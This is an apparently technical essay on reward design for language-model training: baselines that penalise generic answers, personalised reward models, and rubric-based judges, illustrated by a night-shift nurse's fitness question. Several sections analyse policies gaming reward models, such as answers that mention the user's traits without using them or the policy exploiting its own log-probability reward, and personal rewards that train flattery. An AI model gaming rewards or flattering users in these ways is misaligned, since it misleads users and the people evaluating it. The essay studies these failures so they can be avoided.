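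Results on other measures were more mixed. An outside reward model scored the contrastive version's summaries higher 74% of the time, but its conversational answers only 54.4% of the time and its answers on the second safety dataset 51.8%. With a Mistral model, the contrastive version scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 6.88 for PPO. The difference was clearer on prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers, which succeeded 4.3% of the time, down from 11.6%.

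Some of the gain may come from less noisy training. The predictions of PPO's second network already serve as a baseline, but subtracting most of the variation between prompts first makes the remaining reward easier to predict. This explanation also fits the helpfulness results, where the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 points with one baseline answer to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. The harmlessness results show no such trend, with leads of 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7 points.

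Shen and colleagues also changed the scale of the reward. Their PPO implementation normally divides rewards by a running standard deviation. They found that this slowed learning, because the standard deviation kept growing, and that training went better without it. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by the running mean of the original reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive one. If these means are 2.0 and 0.5, every gap between answers becomes four times as large. With the weight of the KL penalty, β, still at 0.05, this has the same effect as lowering β to 0.0125. The multiplier could be much larger early in training, because the policy starts as the supervised model and its contrastive rewards average about zero. Unlike the subtraction, this rescaling changes the optimal policy, and it could account for much of the improvement.

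The paper's own explanation is a theorem that, for binary rewards, a prompt's average contrastive reward shrinks as the reward model makes more mistakes on that prompt. This is meant to make training less sensitive to unreliable scores. However, a prompt's average reward doesn't affect the expected gradient, so the theorem doesn't explain how subtracting the baseline could change what the policy learns.

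None of these tests measures generic answers separately. The helpfulness comparison comes closest, because GPT-4 was instructed to prefer "more tailored responses" along with better instruction-following. Judging helpfulness without the human annotators, GPT-4 favoured the contrastive version by 9.8 points. That margin could reflect better tailoring or any of the other qualities in the instructions.

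The same subtraction can do harm when developers use scores to pick training data from many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 1,512 human-rated answers to 378 prompts and, for each of six reward models, kept the 30% that the model scored highest. These averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model, while a random selection would average 2.83. Subtracting the mean score of 12 reference answers to each prompt didn't change how answers to the same prompt ranked, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, because it removed information about which prompts had good answers. Models fine-tuned on the two selections showed no difference in a preliminary test, so the practical harm may be small.

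### Subtracting the score the answer would get elsewhere

To change the order of G and S, the baseline has to differ between them. Let $\bar r(y)$ be the cross-prompt average, meaning the mean score that the same answer would get if it were given to other prompts $x'$. The adjusted reward is

$$R_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \bar r(y), \qquad \bar r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[r(x',y)\big],$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because $\bar r(y)$ varies with the answer, it can't be moved outside the sum in the proof, and the extra term no longer vanishes. It lowers the probability of answers that would score well anywhere. Under the optimal policy, the log-odds of S over G rise by $\lambda\,[\bar r(G) - \bar r(S)]/\beta$.

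The cross-user average works the same way, but it keeps the prompt and varies the user. If the nurse types only "How do I get fit?" and the reward model is given a profile that mentions her shifts, developers could score S for her and for a sample of other users, then subtract λ times the sample's average from her score. This requires a reward model whose scores depend on the profile. Otherwise, each answer gets the same score for every user, and the subtraction only multiplies all the scores by 1 − λ.

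At λ = 1, the cross-prompt version removes any part of the score that depends on the answer alone. It is a rough way to remove the prompt-free reward, and a few extreme scores can dominate it, a weakness Mao and colleagues point out in plain averages.

### A precedent from dialogue research

Dialogue researchers tried a closely related correction before reward models were common. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) applied it to neural networks trained to predict the next line of a conversation. Without the correction, a model trained on film subtitles gave "I don't know" as its most likely reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?". Only 0.45% of its training sentences contained that phrase, yet four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies.

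Instead of choosing the reply $T$ that was most probable given the message $S$, Li and colleagues chose the one that maximised

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T).$$

At λ = 1 this is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which measures how much more likely the reply becomes once the message is known. "I don't know" has a high probability after almost any message, so it loses heavily in the second term. By Bayes' rule, the objective ranks replies in the same order as

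$$(1-\lambda) \log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T),$$

which rewards replies from which one could guess the message. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains the idea by noting that "I don't know" could follow almost any question, so it gives little clue to the original one.

Li and colleagues applied the formula only when choosing replies, not in training, because they considered it difficult to train on the objective directly and wanted to adjust λ without retraining. Each form caused problems. Subtracting $\log p(T)$ penalises fluent sentences as well as stock ones, so the system began to select ungrammatical replies. They fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. The Bayes form requires a complete reply to estimate $p(S \mid T)$, so they generated a list of candidates in the ordinary way and then reranked it. This works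 only if the list contains a specific reply. GRPO has the same limitation when S is missing from the group.

Both forms improved the results. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. On film dialogue, where the candidate lists were mostly bland, the direct penalty did better, raising BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, compared with 1.44 for reranking. Crowdworkers compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred the reranked ones by a modest margin of 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14). However, they had been instructed to prefer the more specific reply, so this result shows that the method made replies more specific but is weaker evidence that people would like them better.

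Later work applied the idea during training. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) trained a second model to predict the message from the reply and used it to guide the model that writes the replies. Some methods for choosing the next word still use the original formula. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a word's probability with and without the most recent context.

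The dialogue objective penalises common replies, as measured by $\log p(T)$, while the reward version penalises replies that would score well elsewhere, as measured by $\bar r(y)$. Only the reward version therefore penalises an unusual answer that suits everyone. But it has its own equivalent of the grammar problem, because it halves the reward for clear writing at λ = 0.5 and removes it at λ = 1.

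### How large should λ be?

Suppose the reward model scores three answers to the nurse who said she works nights. One poor answer, W, repeats "nurse", "night shift" and "get fit" in nearly every sentence and contains no usable plan. The model also scores each answer as a reply to other people's fitness questions, and we average those scores for each answer.

| Answer | Own prompt | Other prompts | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
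|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, generic | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | −3.2 |
| S, specific | 6.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| W, prompt's words without a plan | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.75 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

S scores 0.5 lower than G on the nurse's prompt, but its average elsewhere is 4.8 lower than G's, so S ranks above G once λ exceeds 0.5/4.8, or about 0.10. W scores 1.5 lower than S both on the nurse's prompt and elsewhere, so it ranks above S once λ exceeds 1. S therefore ranks first when λ is between about 0.10 and 1. Within that range, W ranks above G once λ exceeds about 0.32, which could matter only for a policy that can't write S.

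W wins at high λ because making an answer worse for other users lowers its cross-prompt average, and this is much easier than improving the answer for the nurse. A copy of G that only adds a mention of her night shifts could also exploit the correction. If it kept G's score of 7.0 on her prompt, it would beat S at λ = 0.5 as long as its average on other prompts fell below 3.0.

The safe range for λ also depends on the other prompts. In the table they are all about fitness. Suppose instead that 90% of them are about tax, and that each of the three answers scores 0.5 on those. The averages become 1.13 for G, 0.65 for S and 0.50 for W. S then overtakes G only when λ exceeds about 1.04, and W overtakes S only when λ exceeds 10. A fixed λ between 0.10 and 1 would therefore work with the fitness prompts but fail with this mixture. Closely related prompts are more useful because they separate advice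 for the nurse from advice for anyone who wants to get fit. With eight answers and a shared set of 16 other prompts, the correction adds 128 reward-model scores to the usual eight.

The correction can also penalise answers that ought to be generic. Suppose the nurse asks how much sleep adults need. The plain correct answer scores 7.0 for her and everyone else, while a rambling version about hospital rotas scores 6.5 for her and 4.0 for other users. Subtracting λ times the cross-user average would put the rambling version ahead once λ exceeds 0.17. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) similarly warns that if training treats other users' data purely as examples of what to avoid, it penalises knowledge and preferences that the target user shares with them.

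### Comparing each answer with a stock one

A developer might instead write one stock answer to each prompt and reward the policy for beating it. If the reward model scores the stock answer $g$ separately from the policy's answer $y$, the order of the policy's possible answers stays the same. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, $y$ beats $g$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,g)\big)$. This rises with $r(x,y)$ because $r(x,g)$ is fixed for the prompt. If the stock answer scores 6.8, then G beats it 55% of the time, S 43% and W 14%. A better or worse stock answer would change these percentages but not the order.

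Using the win probability as the reward compresses high scores. An answer 3 points above the stock one wins 95% of the time, and one 6 points above it wins 99.8% of the time, so the additional 3 points raise the reward by only about 0.05. This could weaken the incentive to write the occasional excellent specific plan.

The order can change only if a judge reads both answers together. Such a judge could call G a tie because it repeats the stock answer almost point for point, and call S a win because it deals with the night shifts. These verdicts need not correspond to any difference between two separately assigned scores. They aren't guaranteed to favour S, though, because a judge that favours familiar advice may favour it just as much when both answers contain it. The judge might also reward any departure from the stock answer, including a useless one. A training judge may also have to read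 each pair in both orders, since GPT-4 sometimes reversed its verdict when Shen and colleagues swapped the two answers.

Developers have trained models with this kind of judge, but with a different comparison answer. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a reward model that reads the policy's answer alongside a reference and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For open-ended tasks, the reference was the best of several answers from a supervised model. Comparison with a strong answer tests general quality, and the strong answer may itself be generic. Reading two answers together evidently didn't make the judge hard to exploit, since the researchers found more frequent and more severe reward hacking on prompts with higher scores. They chose to begin training on prompts with lower scores.

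### Evidence from current training

There is very little direct evidence that answer-dependent baselines help in current reward training. The nearest experiment subtracts a log-probability instead of an average reward. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, gave models a request together with a description $c$ of the user, and trained them with PPO on

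$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y,c) + \alpha\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x,c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how well the answer addressed the user's description. The term in brackets is large when the description makes the answer much more likely, so it adds almost nothing to the reward for an answer the model would give to anyone. It is the dialogue objective with the user's description in place of the message.

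The experiment tested five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and a larger AI judge assessed each on three personalisation datasets. Compared with training on the judge's rating alone, adding the bracketed term raised the win rate in 11 of the 15 cases and lowered it in four. On PRISM, a dataset of real conversations from 75 countries, the win rate rose by 0.5 to 12.2 points for all five models, but most of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The test sets contained only 84 to 200 items. Two of the four declines are also doubtful, because two different models have the same reported win rate and variation between runs (74.5 ± 8.67) on one dataset.

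Training on the bracketed term alone, without the judge's rating, did not reliably improve the models. The trained models beat untrained models given the same user description in eight of the 15 cases, but the smallest Qwen model's win rate on one dataset fell from 63.5% to 39.7%. Nam and colleagues got better results in most cases by training directly on pairs of answers written with and without the right description.

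They suspect that the PPO versions encouraged reward hacking because the policy being trained supplies both log-probabilities. The policy can raise the reward by making an answer less likely when the description is missing, without improving the answer it gives when the description is there. A frozen reward model's cross-user average would prevent this, since the policy can't change how that model scores an answer. W could still exploit it.

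*UpSkill* (2026) also uses a baseline that depends on the answer, but does so to encourage the policy to approach the same prompt in different ways. It gives the policy one of several numbered "skills" with each prompt, and rewards answers that are more likely under that number than they are on average across all the numbers. This could restore variety across samples, but it doesn't train the policy to fit its answer to the nurse, because the numbers carry no information about her.

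## Reward models that learn what each user wants

A personalised reward model receives the prompt, the answer and some information about the user, such as past choices between answers or a description of the user's life. Its score, $r_u(x,y)$, can differ between users $u$ even when the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ are the same.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a simple example of the possible gain. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that can't tell them apart satisfies at most 51% of them, by always giving the more popular answer. Choosing at random in proportion to the votes does slightly worse, at 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50%. A system that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone. If $z_u$ is the chance that user $u$ prefers the first answer, knowing the user raises the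 best possible success rate from

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z_u],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_u]\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_u,\, 1-z_u)\big].$$

The two are equal if everyone prefers the same answer, so a personal reward helps only where people disagree. In the example of shift workers, new parents and retired runners, the best single answer is G, with an average rating of 6. Giving each group its own plan raises the average to 9.

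### A user as a short list of weights

A factorised reward describes each user by a few numbers:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The features $\phi_k$ score an answer the same way for everyone, and the weight $w_{u,k}$ sets how much feature $k$ counts for user $u$. Suppose one feature measures how well a plan suits an irregular week and another measures how easy the plan is to start. G scores 0.2 and 1.0 on them, and S scores 1.0 and 0.3. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the nurse's reward is 0.80 for G and 1.65 for S. A student's weights of 0.3 and 1.2 give 1.26 for G and 0.66 for S, which reverses the ranking.

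Barreto and colleagues proposed this design at about the same time as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). In both versions, a neural network learns the features from comparisons, each labelled with an anonymous rater number. Training adjusts the features and the raters' weights together until they predict which answer each rater chose.

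This joint fit is unstable because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the scores unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, starts from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' choices, which finds the main patterns of disagreement. It then refines the fit with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much more from run to run.

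For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. If $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers in comparison $s$, the new weights $w$ minimise

$$-\sum_s \log \sigma\big(w \cdot \Delta\phi_s\big) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. The second term keeps the weights near zero until there is enough evidence to move them. Suppose κ is 1 and the nurse chooses S over G once. The difference in features is (0.8, −0.7), the fitted weights are about 0.31 and −0.27, and the model predicts that she would choose S over G 61% of the time. Three such choices would raise the prediction to 72%.

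Repeating one comparison is a poor use of her time, though. It shows that she values a suitable plan more than an easy start, but not whether she would like a plan that is better on both. PReF therefore looks for the comparison with the largest value of

$$\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1} \Delta\phi, \qquad H = \kappa I + \sum_s \sigma'(w \cdot \Delta\phi_s)\, \Delta\phi_s \Delta\phi_s^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ is large in directions that earlier comparisons have covered, so the formula favours a direction they have not covered. PReF then generates two answers that differ in that direction. In one experiment, 15 comparisons chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random.

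### What factorised rewards achieve

PReF uses the personal reward to choose or steer answers as the model generates them, rather than training a separate policy for each user. Shenfeld and colleagues first tested it on simulated users, each with two preferences such as brevity or formality. An AI judge playing the user preferred the personalised answer to the original model's in 77% of cases after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. VPL, an earlier method that summarises a user's past choices in a learned code, scored 78% after five comparisons and 80% after both ten and twenty.

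Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval 57–77%), although the features came entirely from simulated users. Only the adapted version was rewritten, so some of this gain may come from rewriting itself rather than from matching the person.

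Barreto and colleagues tested their version on 500 simulated users who had provided no training data. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons per user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in the prompt.

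In the same experiment, Barreto and colleagues also took a pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer to each new user. This did no better than the original model. They conclude that features learned without knowing who made each choice don't capture how people differ, so developers can't personalise an existing pooled model this way.

The training data should also come from many people. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the variance of the measured training loss is

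$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of one rater's loss and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between raters' average losses. Suppose these are 0.09 and 0.01. A thousand comparisons from a thousand people give a standard error of 0.010. The same number from ten people gives 0.033, and even unlimited comparisons from those ten would give 0.032.

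Barreto and colleagues used each reward, personal and pooled, to select the best of up to 40 existing answers, without training a policy. The personal reward's advantage grew with the number of candidates.

Most of the features in these tests concern style. When asked to describe the features PReF had learned, GPT-4 produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Factorised rewards suit tastes like these, which apply to almost any prompt, better than they suit a user's circumstances, which matter only for some prompts. To take account of the nurse's night shifts, for example, the network would need a feature for whether a response suits irregular hours, and her few choices would have to reveal that she values it.

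### From simulated users to real ones

Personal weights can make predictions worse for people outside the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated users with very diverse preferences. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new users. A pooled reward model, which treats everyone alike, predicted 90.5% of the new users' choices.

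Lee and colleagues' own method, VRF, represents a user's preferences by a bell curve instead of a single point. The curve narrows as the user makes more comparisons and is wider when those comparisons conflict. Its distance from a set of shared preference types determines the user's weights, so VRF can draw on common patterns for someone with little history. VRF predicted 95.1% of the new users' choices in the same test.

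On PRISM's real conversations, the differences were much smaller. The pooled model reached 60.1% and VRF 61.8%, while three earlier personalised methods scored between 59.2% and 60.8%. Disagreements between real users are less clear-cut than those between simulated ones, and PRISM has an average of only 5.7 conversations per user.

Meta-learning tries to make better use of such short histories by training the starting point from which each user's weights adapt. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, again use weights on shared reward functions. Every user begins with the same weights $w_0$, and a small amount of data $D_u$ moves them:

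$$w_u = w_0 - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w_0; D_u),$$

where $L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and η is the step size. Training then measures the loss of $w_u$ on that user's other comparisons, and adjusts $w_0$ and the shared functions to reduce it. The starting point is therefore good if a small step from it works well for many different people.

In the earlier example, suppose the starting weights are 0.6 for suiting an irregular week and 0.9 for ease of starting, so G scores 0.15 higher than S. If the nurse chooses S once, a step with η = 0.5 changes the weights to about 0.82 and 0.71, and S then scores about 0.15 higher than G. If a student starts with the same weights and chooses G once, the weights move in the opposite direction.

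On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method reached 64.9%, only half a point above the 64.4% of a pooled model built on the same pretrained reward model. A newer pretrained model raised the method's score to 65.3%. The personal step may not account for the whole half-point gain. The published settings give each user one step of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, which moves each weight by only about 0.001. A step that small can rarely reorder two answers unless the shared functions produce very large scores.

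Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to users whose choices are hard to predict. Accuracy for the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy was still about 38%, worse than guessing. Chance could explain much of this low figure. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten independent test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

### Judges that write criteria for each user

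A generative judge can identify which facts about a user matter for the current prompt. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one to read three of a user's past comparisons and write a short description of the person. The judge then writes weighted criteria and scores each answer against them.

The criteria change with the prompt. For one PRISM user who asked for music, the judge gave 10 points out of 100 to creativity and 10 to variety. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it gave 15 points to philosophical engagement. For the nurse, such a judge might give 50 points to fitting the plan around her shifts, 30 to accuracy and 20 to clarity. If G scores 2, 9 and 9 out of 10 on these criteria and S scores 9, 8 and 8, their weighted averages are 5.5 for G and 8.5 for S.

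A judge that overlooked the shifts would have little reason to prefer S. Even P-GenRM's published criteria give most of their weight to qualities that almost any user would want. Helpfulness, factual accuracy and clear writing made up 65 of the 100 points in the music example, and similar criteria made up 75 in the philosophical one.

Training has three stages. The judge first learns to imitate evaluations that OpenAI's o3 wrote, filtered for quality. It then trains with GRPO on a reward of 1 for ranking the user's preferred answer first, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for covering preferences that the user stated or that a model inferred. The last stage drops the bonus and adds progressively harder comparisons.

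The judge's accuracy depends heavily on how many past comparisons it has from each user. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, its accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three. A fourth didn't help. The pooled model reached 67.2%, so a developer with only one or two comparisons per user would have done better to use the pooled model.

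P-GenRM can also write several evaluations and average their scores. Combining 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with eight based on similar users raised accuracy to 75.9%. Using only the eight based on similar users reduced it to 66.9%, and using 16 of them alongside the user's own gave 72.6%. Other people's preferences help make a noisy estimate more stable, but including too many brings back the problem of pooling preferences across users.

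| Method | Test | Data from each user | Pooled model | Personalised model | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | A small set of comparisons | 60.1% | 61.8% | Better choices in best-of-n |
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.4% | 64.9% | Not tested |
| P-GenRM | PRISM | 3 comparisons | 63.3% | 65.3% | Not tested |
| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena | 3 comparisons | 67.2% | 72.7% | Trained policy rated 3.35 out of 5, up from 2.95 |

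The rows use different models and selections of users, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, and three AI judges that had no part in the training rated how well its answers suited each user. The policy also beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training, which scored 3.16. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy on a pooled reward for comparison, so the gain could come partly from reward training in general.

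### Telling personal quality from general quality

A reward model can pick the answer a user prefers because that answer is better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) was designed to rule this out. It uses 2,830 questions from a dataset that lists what the person asking each question wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two well-written answers, one that met these wishes and one that deliberately avoided them.

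Human raters confirmed that the pairs differed mainly in personal fit. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, the first kind of answer averaged about 4.9 and the second, which ignored those wishes, about 1.5. The second kind also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, so general quality wasn't quite equal.

No reward model exceeded 75.9% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. The models received no information about the user in this test, so they couldn't be expected to identify a private preference. The result is therefore better evidence of how far general quality overlaps with personal fit than of a failure to personalise, which is how Ma and colleagues describe it. Style alone partly predicts the right answer, since a simple classifier that counted common function words picked it in 61–65% of cases.

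When Gemini 3 Flash received the actual list of wishes, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. Checking an answer against a known list is therefore easy, and the difficulty is in working out what the user wants. Adding the user's past questions directly to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes. This supports writing criteria before scoring.

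*PersonaFeedback* (2025) separates the two steps differently, by giving models an explicit description of the user. Even strong models had trouble with its hardest cases, in which both answers are personalised and differ only subtly. People find these cases difficult too. Knowing that the nurse works nights is enough to reject G, but choosing between two plans for night workers also requires judging which would be easier for her to follow.

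Accuracy on fixed pairs is also a weak predictor of how well a reward model works in training. Ma and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO, once with each of six reward models. Four of the six trained policies met users' wishes less often in at least one subject area than the policy did before training. The runs had no KL penalty, which probably made these declines worse. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best policy, with an average score of 0.329, compared with 0.333 for the best and 0.136 before training. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

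### Naming the user's traits without using them

Policies trained on personal rewards can also learn to mention the night shifts and then give the advice in G. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that single-score rewards lead to long answers with this kind of superficial personalisation. A mention of the user's job is easier to write than a suitable plan, and easier for a reward model to recognise.

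The optimal policy can produce the superficial answer more often than S even when the reward model scores S higher. Suppose the reference model writes G 75% of the time, a superficial version of G that mentions night shifts 20% of the time, and S 5% of the time. Their personal rewards are 0.5, 1.4 and 1.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the superficial version 60% of the time and S 40% of the time, because S's lead of 0.1 is too small to offset its lower probability under the reference model.

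In the paper's method, a generative reward model writes a critique along with its scores. The policy revises its answer in response, and training uses both the original and the revision. The critique could identify a specific flaw, such as workouts that ignore the nurse's sleep schedule, which a single number can't express. The revision may also give the policy an answer like S to learn from when its own samples contain none. With answer length controlled, the method improved Qwen2.5-7B's win rate by an average of 11%. A 14-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-4.1 on the paper's personalisation tests.

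### When a personal reward stops working

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) identifies two failures that appear when a personal reward selects among many candidate answers. In one, which affects a whole user, the reward model gives all that person's candidates nearly the same score, so selection becomes close to random and the user gets whatever the policy would have given anyone. Lee and colleagues mention a related problem in VPL, whose learned code for a user can stop carrying information when there are few comparisons to learn from.

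The other failure affects single queries. The reward model generally works for the user but badly overrates one flawed answer, which a search through more candidates is more likely to find. The paper's remedy is a probabilistic reward model, which represents how uncertain a score is.

VRF includes one version of this idea. If the shared reward functions disagree about two answers, it reduces its confidence in the result:

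$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

where μ is the weighted average of the score gaps, $s^2$ is their weighted variance and π is the number 3.14. Suppose a user's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two functions put S ahead of G by 2 and −1. The average lead is 0.8, which would normally mean that the user chooses S 69% of the time. The variance is 2.16, so VRF predicts 64% instead.

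On PRISM, this brought predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the pooled model. But the formula never changes which of two answers is ahead, because the square root is always positive. It can improve the weights and features that training produces, but once those are fixed, it can't lower an overrated answer's rank.

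Subtracting the uncertainty from the score could do that, but it would favour G for users the system has little information about, just as training on the low end of each answer's range would. In the example with three groups, if the system assigns probability $p$ to the user being a shift worker, the expected rating of the shift workers' plan is $3 + 6p$, which exceeds G's 6 once $p$ passes 50%. If the system subtracts one standard deviation from each rating, the plan scores higher than G only once $p$ passes 85%.

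### Asking the same questions of everyone

Asking the user questions can reduce this uncertainty, but training can make the questions generic too. In *Cold-Start Personalization* (2026), a model trained to ask questions asked eight different users the same ones.

A fixed opening question such as "What does your week look like?" can be sensible, because it is useful for the shift worker, the new parent and the retired runner, and the system has no reason yet to treat them differently. Fixed follow-ups are a problem because the most useful question now depends on what the user has said. Once the shift worker has mentioned her rota, the system would learn more by asking how she sleeps after a night shift than by asking about childcare, while the reverse is true for the new parent.

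Reward training can miss this if the score comes only at the end of the conversation. A list of questions that works fairly well for everybody gets a steady reward. To learn a good follow-up for night workers, the policy has to try one with enough of them and then link the better final answer to that question. PReF avoids this problem because it doesn't learn a questioning policy. After each answer, it recalculates its uncertainty about the user and uses that to choose the next comparison.

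### Flattery and narrower choices

A reward fitted to one person's choices may train the model to tell that person what they want to hear. Suppose half of all users believe that exercising on an empty stomach burns more fat, the other half believe it doesn't, and everyone scores an answer 1 point higher if it agrees with them. These preferences cancel out in a pooled reward, but the 1-point difference remains in a personal reward, and training at β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A pooled reward would also favour general praise, because most people like it, but personalisation adds the risk of flattering a user's particular beliefs.

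A reward model fitted to one person can also narrow what that person sees. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward trained on past choices may reinforce biases and reduce exposure to other perspectives. At β = 0.1, a reader who picks thrillers over other stories 60% of the time could get them 98% of the time, the same increase as for a 60/40 majority. A pooled reward would also narrow the choice, but to whatever suits the most readers.

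None of these methods has been tested for flattery, so the size of the risk is unknown. The case for personal rewards is strongest when they adapt answers to a user's circumstances. The nurse's shifts are a good reason to change her training days, and changing them doesn't require agreeing with her about anything. The objection is stronger when a reward learns from choices between opinions, especially since a few comparisons can't show whether she picked an answer because it was useful or because it agreed with her.

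One safeguard is to personalise only part of the reward. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. If those features had the same fixed weights for everyone, a user's history couldn't reduce them. P-GenRM lets the judge set these weights, which gave factual accuracy 20 points out of 100 for the music request and 25 for the philosophical one. If a user often preferred pleasing but false answers, the judge could give accuracy almost no weight.

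## Prompt-specific rubrics and diversity terms in the training objective

A judge can score answers against written criteria even when it knows nothing about the user beyond the prompt. Before training starts, a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, and the judge checks every answer against it. This can rank a specific answer above a generic one. Diversity terms stop the policy from settling on one answer when several are good.

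### What a criterion has to ask

Suppose the rubric for the nurse who works nights has four criteria. On each criterion, an answer earns the full weight for "yes", half for "part" and nothing for "no".

| Criterion | Weight | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits meals around a night shift | 3 | no | yes |
| Keeps hard training away from the end of a night shift | 3 | no | yes |
| Gives a weekly amount of exercise | 2 | yes | part |
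| Is supportive | 1 | yes | yes |

G earns 3 of the 9 points, or 0.33, and S earns 8, or 0.89. Stock advice can't earn the first six points, however well written it is. Both answers meet "is supportive", so that criterion can't affect their order, and its weight narrows the gap between their scores. If the rubric consisted only of "is supportive", "is accurate" and "is clear", both answers would score 1.

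"Mentions the night shift" would also be a poor criterion, because G could meet it by adding one sentence. The criterion has to be about how the plan uses that fact.

### Writing the rubric before the answers exist

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a full training pipeline around such rubrics. A small model first sorts the prompt into one of six types, such as decision support or creative writing. GPT-5 then writes weighted criteria from the prompt alone, following general instructions and a module for that type. Under the decision-support module, GPT-5 should write criteria that check whether the answer adjusts its recommendation to the user's constraints, and avoid shallow ones such as "has a natural tone". Under the general instructions, it should also write criteria that can distinguish between answers that are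 all basically acceptable.

Another model writes short programs to check explicit requirements such as length or required phrases. During training, an AI judge marks each criterion separately and also gives the whole answer a score from 0 to 10. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + s_{\text{code}} + a\, s_{\text{overall}}}{2 + a},$$

where $a$ is the weight of the overall score. If the prompt has no requirements that a program can check, $s_{\text{code}}$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + a$.

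Suppose the judge gives G 8 out of 10 overall and S 7. With $a = 1$ and the four criteria above, G's reward is 0.57 and S's is 0.79. With the three vague criteria, G gets 0.90 and S 0.85, and G leads only because of its higher overall score. Weng and colleagues reduce $a$ from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps, because answers to the same prompt become more alike in overall quality during training. By the end, S would have a larger lead under the specific rubric, and the two answers would tie under the vague one.

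They also subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by its standard deviation, so that small differences between rubric scores stay small. In a trial run, the policy improved faster this way.

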